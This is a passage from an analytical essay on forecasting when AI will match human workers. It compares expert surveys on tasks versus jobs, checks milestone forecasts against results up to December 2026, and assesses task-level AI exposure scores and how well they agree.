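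Asking about jobs instead of tasks has a much larger effect than asking for probabilities instead of years. It moved the 2023 date from 24 years away to 93, a difference of 69 years, while asking for probabilities added 17. Asking about jobs nearly quadrupled the waiting time, and asking for probabilities doubled it.

The effect is also larger than the most striking difference between groups of researchers. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Both groups expected FAOL much later, in 104 and 169 years respectively, so the gap between tasks and jobs doesn't come from just one region's researchers.

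### From half the tasks to nearly all of them

A 2018 survey suggests that the last few tasks account for much of the delay. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and told respondents that jobs consist of such tasks.

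The median respondent thought existing AI could do 21.5% of human tasks, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The version published as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020) rounds the first figure to 22%. Individual answers ranged from almost no tasks to almost all of them, and there is no agreed count of tasks to check them against.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical person:

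| Share of paid human tasks | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) |

Respondents' median forecast was 50 years for AI to do 99% of tasks, twice as long as for 90%. The median was the same when the question required a single broadly capable system to do 99% of tasks.

These figures suggest another reason for the gap in the AI Impacts surveys. People asked about "every task" may have imagined nearly every task, perhaps 90% or 95% of them. Naming the last job to be automated prevents this. If the final few per cent of tasks take decades, as the 2018 respondents believed, this misreading could explain much of the gap.

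AI can be able to do nearly all tasks and still be far from doing all jobs, even if no job is unusually hard. Suppose every job has 20 tasks and the tasks that AI can't do are scattered among them at random. When AI can do 90% of all tasks, about 88% of jobs still contain at least one task it can't do. When it can do 99%, about 18% of jobs still contain one.

The 2018 answers are also inconsistent. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of tasks in ten years, but gave only an even chance that it could do 50% by then. Someone whose best guess is 60% should think it more likely than not that AI will reach 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out 15 people whose answers implied that AI would never do 99% of tasks, which makes their median date somewhat earlier. Grace and colleagues kept such answers in 2023 by recording "never" as 100 million years.

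### Newer forecasts

AI has advanced a great deal since October 2023, and the survey's dates are now old. For current views, the best source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
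- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition covers all the occupations in its scope but lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks in each. It also excludes physical work, so a system's inability to use a handtruck, as a shipping clerk does, could delay HLMI and FAOL but not AGI under this definition.

The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

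The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be. Take an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so her overall 50% date is about 2057 rather than 2050.

The same assumption, that FAOL comes this century, would move the 2023 respondents' date for all jobs from 2116 to about 2060. A straight line between their 10% date of 2037 and their 50% date of 2116 gives about a 42% chance of FAOL by 2100, and the line reaches half of that, 21%, around 2059. The interpolation is crude, but it shows that 2050 and 2116 are much closer than they look.

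The 2026 results also suggest that the word "occupation" doesn't always produce distant dates. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the institute asked different people, more than two years later, about an easier kind of work, and didn't ask them to name the last job.

The panel seems to have been cautious about the near future. It also forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast therefore implied an increase of less than 20 minutes over the remaining seven months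 of the year.

Individual forecasters were revising their dates at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks people who publish and update their dates. Everyone in it who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. FutureSearch defines the target as the point when AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. That is a much lower bar than automating all jobs, and FutureSearch acknowledges that some of the forecasters had a rather different event in mind.

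### Which date is closer to the truth?

A researcher who wants consistent answers from the 2023 survey has to move HLMI later, FAOL earlier, or both.

The argument for moving the HLMI date later is that people asked about it directly can easily forget the hardest cases. The FAOL questions partly break the problem down, because people judged five jobs before judging the whole, although no formula combined their answers. Dating an event that requires every job also calls for thinking about the last job to be automated, which on this view the FAOL group did and the HLMI group did not.

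But the accuracy of the FAOL group's answers depends on whether respondents pick the right last job and date it well. In 2023 they most often nominated computer and mathematical occupations (91 nominations), followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77). AI has since made some of its fastest progress in programming and mathematics. These occupations may still contain tasks that will take a long time to automate, but they now look like odd choices for the last jobs to be automated. If people systematically overrate the difficulty of work like their own, asking them to think harder about it will make their dates too late.

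A third estimate from Grace and colleagues seems to favour the earlier date. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered during their time in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years until an area reaches human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, the median is when half of the areas have reached human level, and both HLMI and FAOL may require the slowest areas to reach it too, so 19 years may be too short. But most researchers said that progress had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. We can't tell from the survey which error is larger.

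We can't yet tell which of the two 50% dates is more accurate, because even the earlier one is more than twenty years away. The gap between them is strong evidence that AI researchers don't have a consistent forecast of when machines will match human workers. It doesn't show that asking about jobs is more accurate than asking about tasks, or that thinking about individual jobs first improves the answer. A policymaker who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 as the view of AI researchers has no evidence for choosing that date over the other.

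## How forecasts of single AI tasks turned out

The forecast dates for when AI could do all tasks and all jobs are still decades away, but AI Impacts also asked AI researchers about single tasks, and some of those dates have passed. Comparing these forecasts with what happened shows how well researchers judge the components of a task-by-task forecast.

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, which AI Impacts calls milestones, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 survey repeated them, and the 2023 survey added seven more, making 39. In 2023 each respondent estimated dates for four milestones, so each received about 250 estimates, according to Grace and colleagues.

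A milestone counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced AI labs could reach it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. This is a good definition of capability, but it makes the forecasts hard to score. A public success shows that a task is feasible. But if no AI has beaten the Angry Birds champions, that may be because no lab has tried hard enough. Researchers who ran a similar survey in 2019 instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) explains. Anyone can check those forecasts against the news, but the outcomes also depend on what labs choose to work on and publish.

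### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts against what AI had publicly done by about 6.5 years after the survey. He used the median answers of respondents who had given dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task would be feasible. Because a lab may still need a year to do a feasible task, he scored the forecasts for only the first 5.5 years.

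Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Making every forecast date later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his post), and making every date sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the experts were "in general pretty accurate".

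He had only three points for each milestone, so he rounded. If the median expert gave a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 10, he scored the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. His list of medians and verdicts is enough to rebuild the score:

| Chance after rounding | Milestones | Milestones AI had reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
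| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. More than 70% of the 6.80 comes from the six milestones, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, that AI reached even though the experts' rounded forecast was 10%. Levermore points out that rounding down penalises the experts unfairly, since their real forecast for 5.5 years was usually somewhat higher.

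On the other hand, 0.25 was easy to beat. AI reached fewer than a third of the milestones, so leaning towards "no" on each one was enough. A forecaster who expected AI to reach nine milestones but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

To test whether the experts knew which tasks were easier, Levermore shuffled their forecast dates among the milestones and got a much worse score of 0.31. But he reports only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. Using his rounded probabilities, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. This is weak evidence that the experts could rank the tasks.

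The score also depends heavily on individual verdicts about whether AI had reached a milestone. Levermore first published 0.19 and raised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, another copy of his post. One was beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Its rounded chance was 50%, which adds the same error whatever the verdict, so the whole change came from the other milestone, explaining the AI's moves in a computer game to a layman. If he had also accepted that AI could write a good high-school history essay, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

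Levermore acknowledges how subjective the verdicts are, and his 90% confidence range for the number of milestones reached is 7 to 15. He counted only public achievements, so he may have missed some that labs kept private. He also found no evidence on whether people who forecast well a few years ahead also forecast well over decades, as forecasting a date for HLMI requires.

### The 2022 panel did worse

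In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same 2016 forecasts and at first found them astonishingly good. The experts had predicted that AI would manage the history essay in 2023, and his judges thought it did. AI reached six milestones four or five years before their median dates, while another six had still not been reached although their median dates had passed. Alexander saw no bias towards optimism or pessimism, though his list also includes three milestones that came up to a year late.

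He then looked at the 2022 survey, in which mostly different people answered the same questions. He counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all before the date the 2022 panel had given. For eight of them, the panel had thought there was less than a 10% chance of AI reaching the milestone so soon.

AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that it could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. Alexander acknowledges that a question about something AI could already do may have confused people. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to his judges, reached five more milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

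The direction of these errors is weak evidence by itself, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could be early but not yet late. The size of the errors is better evidence that the forecasts were off, because events given less than a 10% chance should not make up eight of nine successes.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The surveys were six years apart, and the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between them. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same waiting time.

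A habit like this would be a serious problem for decomposition, because it affects the forecast for every task on the list. The 2022 panel also didn't rank the tasks well. Alexander estimates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. The panel expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but AI still hadn't done so when Alexander wrote.

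### The record up to December 2026

The largest errors since then are in mathematics. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026. The survey's wording allows no human input beyond the list of problems, so whether this proof counts depends on how much mathematicians contributed. The milestone also covers other old problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI (October 2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

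A related milestone requires AI to prove theorems good enough for top journals "routinely and autonomously". Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI's manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That looks routine and autonomous, but people supplied the problems, and the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems.

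Forecasts for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, were easier to judge. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, while the best human entrant had scored 90. The 2016 panel had expected AI to match the best entrants in 2051, and the 2022 panel had expected it in 2027.

All seven milestones added in 2023 rule out human help after the initial instructions, whereas most of the older ones don't mention help. For the fine-tuning milestone, an AI has to train an existing language model further, working from a one-sentence instruction. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents given a small open model, a benchmark and ten hours on one chip raised the model's scores. Their instructions were longer than a sentence, but the agents worked without help.

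The best evidence on whether AI can build the payment website, given a full set of specifications, is indirect. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. People may have guided that work closely, but a payment site is a far smaller job. The survey also doesn't specify whether a person is allowed to open the merchant account.

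Another milestone is finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software. The US defence research agency DARPA reported in August 2025 that autonomous systems in its AI Cyber Challenge had found 18 previously unknown flaws in real projects and supplied 11 patches.

It is harder to say whether AI can take a one-sentence question in machine learning, run the study and write a paper fit for a leading conference. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) report in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts when choosing experiments on open-ended research tasks. An AI that chooses experiments this well can probably produce an acceptable paper if it has a coding agent to run them.

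Among the physical milestones, robot running has advanced faster than the 2022 panel expected. The Associated Press reported that in April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, well under the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has. Robots have made less progress on manual tasks. The company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry in 2024, but it was much slower than a shop employee, and no robot appears to have wired a house.

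The table uses the survey's own words where possible. The dates from 2022 are medians that Alexander lists, and those from 2023 are the averages that Grace and colleagues calculated.

| Milestone | Survey | Year of 50% chance | Reached by December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2022 | 2025 | Yes, 2023 | Alexander |
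| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2022 | 2027 | Yes, 2025 | DeepSeek |
| "Download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans" | 2023 | By 2028 | Yes, by 2026 | *PostTrainBench* |
| "Build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing" | 2023 | By 2028 | Almost certainly, by 2026 | 404 Media |
| Find and fix a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | 2023 | By 2033 | Yes, 2025 | DARPA |
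| Machine-learning study and paper, starting from one sentence | 2023 | 2042 | Probably, by 2026 | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" for top journals, and think of them | 2023 | 2045 | Proving yes, 2026; thinking of them unclear | Retraction Watch, Mowshowitz |
| Long-standing open problem: "solve one without more input from humans" | 2023 | 2050 | Yes, 2026 | OpenAI |
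| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race" with a two-legged robot | 2022 | 2032 | Very probably, 2026 | Associated Press |
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | 2027 | Apparently not | Physical Intelligence |
| "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" | 2023 | 2040 | Apparently not | No known demonstration |

The verdicts for 2024 to 2026 come from individual results, not from a panel of judges, so a few could change. The size of the errors also depends on how the answers are summarised. Alexander's 2022 median for publishable theorems is 2037, eight years earlier than the date in the table, which comes from the 2023 answers, although the answers to that question hardly differed between the two years. Using 2037 would reduce the error on theorems from 19 years to 11.

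### Which way the errors ran

The 2022 and 2023 forecasts for work done on a computer mostly gave dates that were too late, sometimes by decades. Games are the main exception. The 2022 panel expected AI to win at Angry Birds by 2024 and to beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen by 2025. Neither appears to have happened, perhaps only because labs lost interest.

Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that AI was moving faster than the 2016 panel had forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The panel gave robots an even chance of folding laundry properly by about 2022, which was too early. Its date of 2026 for the 5-kilometre race was about right.

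We can't yet tell from the later surveys whether researchers are too optimistic about physical work, because the forecast dates for laundry and wiring are still in the future. Until its date passes, a forecast can be shown to be too late but not too early, so the table may make the panels look more pessimistic than they are. More time won't change the 24-year error in the forecast for open problems in mathematics, though.

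Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people predicted what AI would score on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. The typical forecast was close on most of them, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. These forecasters had to look only one year ahead and knew the current scores, while no score existed for how close AI was to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

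Combining tasks would not remove errors like those in the table, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. If a job has only digital tasks and the panel's forecast for each one is 15 years too late, the combined forecast for the job will also be 15 years too late.

For a job that mixes digital and physical work, the forecast date depends on which task AI masters last. Suppose a panel in 2023 had said that AI would master a shipping clerk's paperwork in 2040 and the handtruck in 2035, which would put the whole job at 2040. If AI instead masters the paperwork in 2026 and the handtruck in 2035, the panel would be 14 years off on the paperwork but only five years off on the job. It would also have named the wrong bottleneck task, and might have spent its extra time studying the paperwork.

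Respondents made this kind of mistake in 2023, when they expected AI to wire a house in 2040, write a good machine-learning paper in 2042, prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a famous open problem in 2050. AI Impacts notes that they expected AI to write a bestselling novel around 2030, some twenty years before the open problem. AI has now solved open problems but still can't wire a house.

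The last-task rule relies on this ranking. A panel that orders the tasks correctly can identify the bottleneck even if all its dates are wrong. If the order is wrong, the rule will give most weight to a task that turns out not to matter.

### Truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers

The surveys also asked for direct forecasts of four jobs, which would ideally allow a comparison with the task forecasts. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and working as a surgeon by 2053, according to a copy of the paper's abstract on Longterm Wiki.

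Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 dates for the jobs without printing the years, but they report that the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons had all moved later since 2016. The order of the milestones on their chart suggests a date of about 2035 for truck drivers, who fall between two tasks that respondents expected in 12 years. Retail salespeople come slightly earlier, and surgeons come after the famous open problem, so later than 2050. AI researchers come last of the four, even though their date was about 25 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

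The individual answers behind these averages varied widely. Adamczewski shows that when the 2023 survey asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. The middle 70% ran from 10% to 98%.

None of the four forecasts can be properly scored yet. Truck driving comes closest. The median forecast in 2016 was an even chance that machines could do the job within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and machines still can't do the whole job. But an even chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so this one forecast can't be used to judge the panel's skill. The dates forecast in 2023 are all still in the future.

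Progress on the jobs is uneven. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Motorway driving is also only part of a trucker's job, which can include city streets, inspections and securing the load. *SRT-H* (2025) reports that a robot from Johns Hopkins University completed a key stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a surgeon's help. Operating on organs outside the body, with no bleeding patient, is much easier than a surgeon's job. Shop work combines conversation, which AI can handle, with fetching, folding and arranging goods, where the laundry milestone is still open.

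AI research, which respondents expected to be the last of the four, requires no physical work. In the *TasteVal* tests, AI chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did. But Epoch AI (November 2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six of the recent models it tested fell short of its standard for employees on every task taken from its own work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings.

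## Rating thousands of work tasks for exposure to AI

The surveys of AI researchers covered at most 39 tasks. O*NET lists about 19,000, and no survey appears to have asked experts when AI will be able to do each one. Economists have instead scored these tasks for exposure to AI, usually without dates. A task-by-task forecast of jobs across the whole economy would have to start from judgements like these, so their reliability matters.

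### One task through the rubric

One of the most widely used sets of scores comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, which could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing from the past year. For each task they considered two questions:

1. Could the model alone, through a chat window, at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality? If so, the label is E1.
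2. If not, is it easy to imagine software built on the model that could? If so, the label is E2.

Everything else gets E0. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

One of the rubric's worked examples is an allergist prescribing medication such as antihistamines. The model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a doctor still has to make the final decision, so the label is E2. Eloundou and colleagues then calculate three scores, α, β and ζ. An E2 task counts as 0 in α, which includes only E1 tasks, as a half in β, and as 1 in ζ. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, usually with core tasks counting double.

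None of the labels means AI can do the task. An occupation could score 100% on ζ even if every task still took its workers half as long as it does now. The E2 label also has no time limit, so a rater who can imagine the software gives the same label whether it is one year away or twenty. Eloundou and colleagues say they make no prediction about timing.

### How far the raters agreed

The researchers labelled the activities that clearly need physical work. Contractors who had reviewed language models' outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest, and GPT-4 separately rated every task. The contractors mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from, although the same activity can involve different work in different occupations. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers, who handle money in person, and online merchants, who need only a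 computer.

| Score | What counts | Tasks exposed, human raters | Tasks exposed, GPT-4 | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 15% | 14% | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β | E1 and half of E2 | 31% | 35% | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| ζ | E1 and E2 | 47% | 56% | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement on α is only about six percentage points above chance. Two raters who gave E1 labels at random to 15% and 14% of tasks would agree on about 75% of them, because both would withhold the label from most tasks. The figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. When the researchers reworded the rubric slightly, GPT-4's new α labels correlated with its original ones at only 0.61.

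The raters agreed much better on ζ, since random labels would match only half the time. But ζ mostly separates computer work from manual work, which is an easy distinction. The 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any measure include dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. The raters agreed fairly well on where language models might help one day but poorly on what a chatbot could already do.

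In the best-known result, which uses β, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on the imagined software. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have over half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% have half or more exposed when software counts in full. GovAI's *GPTs are GPTs*, a summary of the study, gives the corresponding shares as 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

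Some individual scores are hard to believe. GPT-4 gave mathematicians 100% on α, which means that a chatbot in early 2023 could at least halve the time a mathematician needs for every task. That was wrong in 2023, though it would look much better as a forecast for 2026. Barbers also scored as fairly exposed, because the average gives cutting hair no more weight than the paperwork. Eloundou and colleagues mention this oddity and raise the more basic worry that most of their analysis fails if a list of tasks isn't a valid description of how people do their jobs.

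### Other inputs, other lists

Earlier researchers built exposure scores from different material. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) used crowdsourced answers to 23 questions about how well each work activity suits machine learning. Felten and colleagues (2021) started from AI's progress in applications such as image recognition, and had online workers judge how closely each application relates to human abilities such as oral comprehension. Webb (2019) extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from AI patents and measured how often the same pairs appear in O*NET's task descriptions, a step that involved no raters.

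The table uses figures from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared the resulting scores.

| Measure | Among the most exposed occupations | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Concierges, mechanical drafters | −0.07 |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | 0.54 |
| Webb | Marine engineers, water treatment operators | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Survey researchers, interpreters | 0.42 |

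No occupation appears in the top five of more than one of these measures. Frey and Osborne's scores for whole occupations also differ, correlating with wages at −0.56.

Epoch AI compared several measures occupation by occupation. Among those that focus on AI, the measure by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and an earlier version of Felten's were the most closely related, but one explained only 8% of the variance in the other. The other AI-focused measures were uncorrelated. Epoch AI could not include Eloundou's ratings because they weren't public at the time.

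An explained variance of 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If the two measures captured the same thing equally well, with unrelated errors, each would explain only about 28% of the true differences between occupations. A more charitable explanation is that they capture different things, since a task can suit machine learning even if nobody has patented a machine for it. In that case, "exposure to AI" covers more than one quantity, and a forecaster has to choose which to use before adding up any tasks.

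### Are tasks easier to judge than jobs?

The case for decomposition depends on experts being able to judge a task better than a whole job. Epoch AI's comparison casts some doubt on this but doesn't refute it, because Webb's measure contains no judgements of tasks and Felten's raters judged abilities. A better test is to ask many experts the same question about the same tasks.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners to rate, on a five-point scale, how far current AI agents could automate 844 tasks that people do on computers. At least two experts rated each task. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The experts disagreed this much even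 though they worked with AI agents for a living and were rating present capabilities. They would probably disagree more about when future capabilities will arrive.

Nobody asked the same 52 people about whole jobs, so there is no equivalent result for jobs. The Austrian survey by Lorenz and colleagues found plenty of disagreement about jobs too, but it asked different experts a different question. There is therefore no good measurement of whether experts disagree more about jobs or about tasks.

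*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), a German study, compares direct judgements with task counts for the same four tax occupations. Tax advisers estimated what percentage of each occupation's core activities could be automated. The official scores, which divide the number of automatable core tasks by the number of all core tasks, were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The advisers' estimates were significantly lower.

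Brüll and colleagues call this underestimation, which assumes that the official count is right. The count gives every core task the same weight and leaves out any work that isn't on the list. Employers may give lower figures because they see clerks doing that unlisted work, or because they don't know what the software can do. Either way, building the answer from parts produced a higher figure, as it did in most of the almanac experiments.

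### Rating the same tasks at four stages

An exposure score could become a forecast if raters judged each task against a series of AI capabilities, each with a date. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) have done most of the work this would need in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and rated each subtask at four stages: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. They date widespread workplace use of the last three to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026.

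The raters are three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each subtask and stage, a model gives three ratings: the share of time saved with AI, whether AI could finish the work unaided as well as a competent worker, and whether a person would still have an advantage. The researchers average the answers over a task's subtasks according to how long each one takes. If *A* is the percentage of time saved, *B* the percentage of the task that AI could complete alone and *C* the percentage on which people keep an advantage, then

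exposure = [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)] ÷ 3

The paper follows one task, preparing a tax return, through all the steps. These are the ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for the last stage, AI agents:

| Subtask | Share of the task's time | Time AI could save | Could AI complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes |
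| Enter the data into tax software | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| Review the completed return | 15% | 65% | Yes |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No |
| Authorise the return for submission | 8% | 35% | No |
| Whole task | 100% | 55% | 80% |

The model predicted that people would keep an advantage only on the last two subtasks, so *C* is 20% and the exposure score is (55 + 80 + 80) ÷ 3, or about 72. With reasoning models, the score was 43 because they could not yet complete any subtask without a person.

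Listing the subtasks shows which work is scored as still needing people, which a single rating would hide, and makes the ratings easier to criticise. For example, Claude judged that agents could gather and review the documents alone, but that this would save only half the time. Under the instructions, a person may do no more than briefly check work that AI has completed alone, so it is unclear what would take up the other half.

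Averaged over all occupations and the three models, exposure rises from about 12 before chatbots to 27, 36 and then 45 in later stages. The models rank tasks in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Their scores differ more in the size of the changes. OpenAI's model gives the highest average score of the three for the first stage and the lowest for the last.

Such close agreement on the ranking is less remarkable than it would be in a human panel, because language models learn from much of the same text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that AI ratings probably repeat the prevailing view of which jobs are at risk. If that view is wrong, adding a fourth or fifth model won't correct the ratings.

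All four stages also describe systems that existed before the researchers ran the ratings in April and August 2026, so the scores cover only past capabilities. To extend them to the future, someone would have to describe a fifth stage and give it a date. The new ratings would be cheap to run, since the three-model run cost about $520.

Those two steps would determine most of the forecast. Each rater reads a description of what AI can and cannot do at every stage, and these descriptions settle many of the answers. The one for agents, for instance, rules out physical work and tasks that need a professional licence. The language models mostly match tasks to these descriptions. A wrong description of AI in 2030 would therefore push thousands of ratings in the same direction, and AI researchers have a poor record of predicting the next few years.

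### Do people use AI where the scores are high?

Data on who uses AI provide at least one outside check on the ratings. Dominski and colleagues compared their scores with a US survey that ran in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Across 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents each, an average of about 45% of workers said they used generative AI at work.

| Measure | Correlation with reported use |
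|---|---|
| Exposure to machine learning before chatbots | −0.01 |
| Exposure to chatbots | 0.40 |
| Exposure to AI agents | 0.57 |
| Change in exposure from the first stage to agents | 0.71 |
| Felten and colleagues, 2023 version for language models | 0.70 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 0.73 |

Eloundou's raters finished more than two years before the survey began, yet their scores account for about half of the variation in use between occupations. The much more detailed ratings of 99,157 subtasks do no better, even with three more years of hindsight. One version, which measures the change from chatbots to reasoning models, reaches 0.77, but it is the best of several the researchers tried.

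Like the employment checks on Frey and Osborne's scores, the correlations test only whether the occupations are ranked in the right order. That order is also easy to get roughly right, because a rater who knew only which jobs people do at a computer would probably do quite well.

AI companies have more detailed data because they can see which tasks people bring to their chatbots. Anthropic has analysed work-related conversations with Claude, and Microsoft has done the same with Copilot. Shao and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that by early 2025 at least some workers in 36% of occupations were using AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. They also found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted AI to take over tasks made up only 1.26% of Claude's usage. The tasks people bring to one company's chatbot depend on who its customers are as well as on what it can do.

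Use of AI is a poor measure of its capability in the survey data too. Exposure rose by almost the same amount for software developers and web developers, but 79% of software developers reported using AI, compared with 43% of web developers. Small samples may explain part of that gap. Among dining room attendants, bartenders' helpers and similar workers, 35% reported using AI, although their exposure rose the least of any occupation. These workers can use a chatbot to help write a message to a manager even though it can't clear tables. AI can also go unused on tasks it could do, because an employer forbids it or a client won't accept it.

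Despite those limits, Dominski and colleagues' data provide the closest thing so far to a direct test of decomposition on AI. In October 2026, they had the same three models rate all 19,281 tasks again, this time treating each task as a whole, using the same stages and three kinds of question.

| | Rated in parts | Rated whole |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for AI agents, Anthropic's model | 47.1 | 32.6 |
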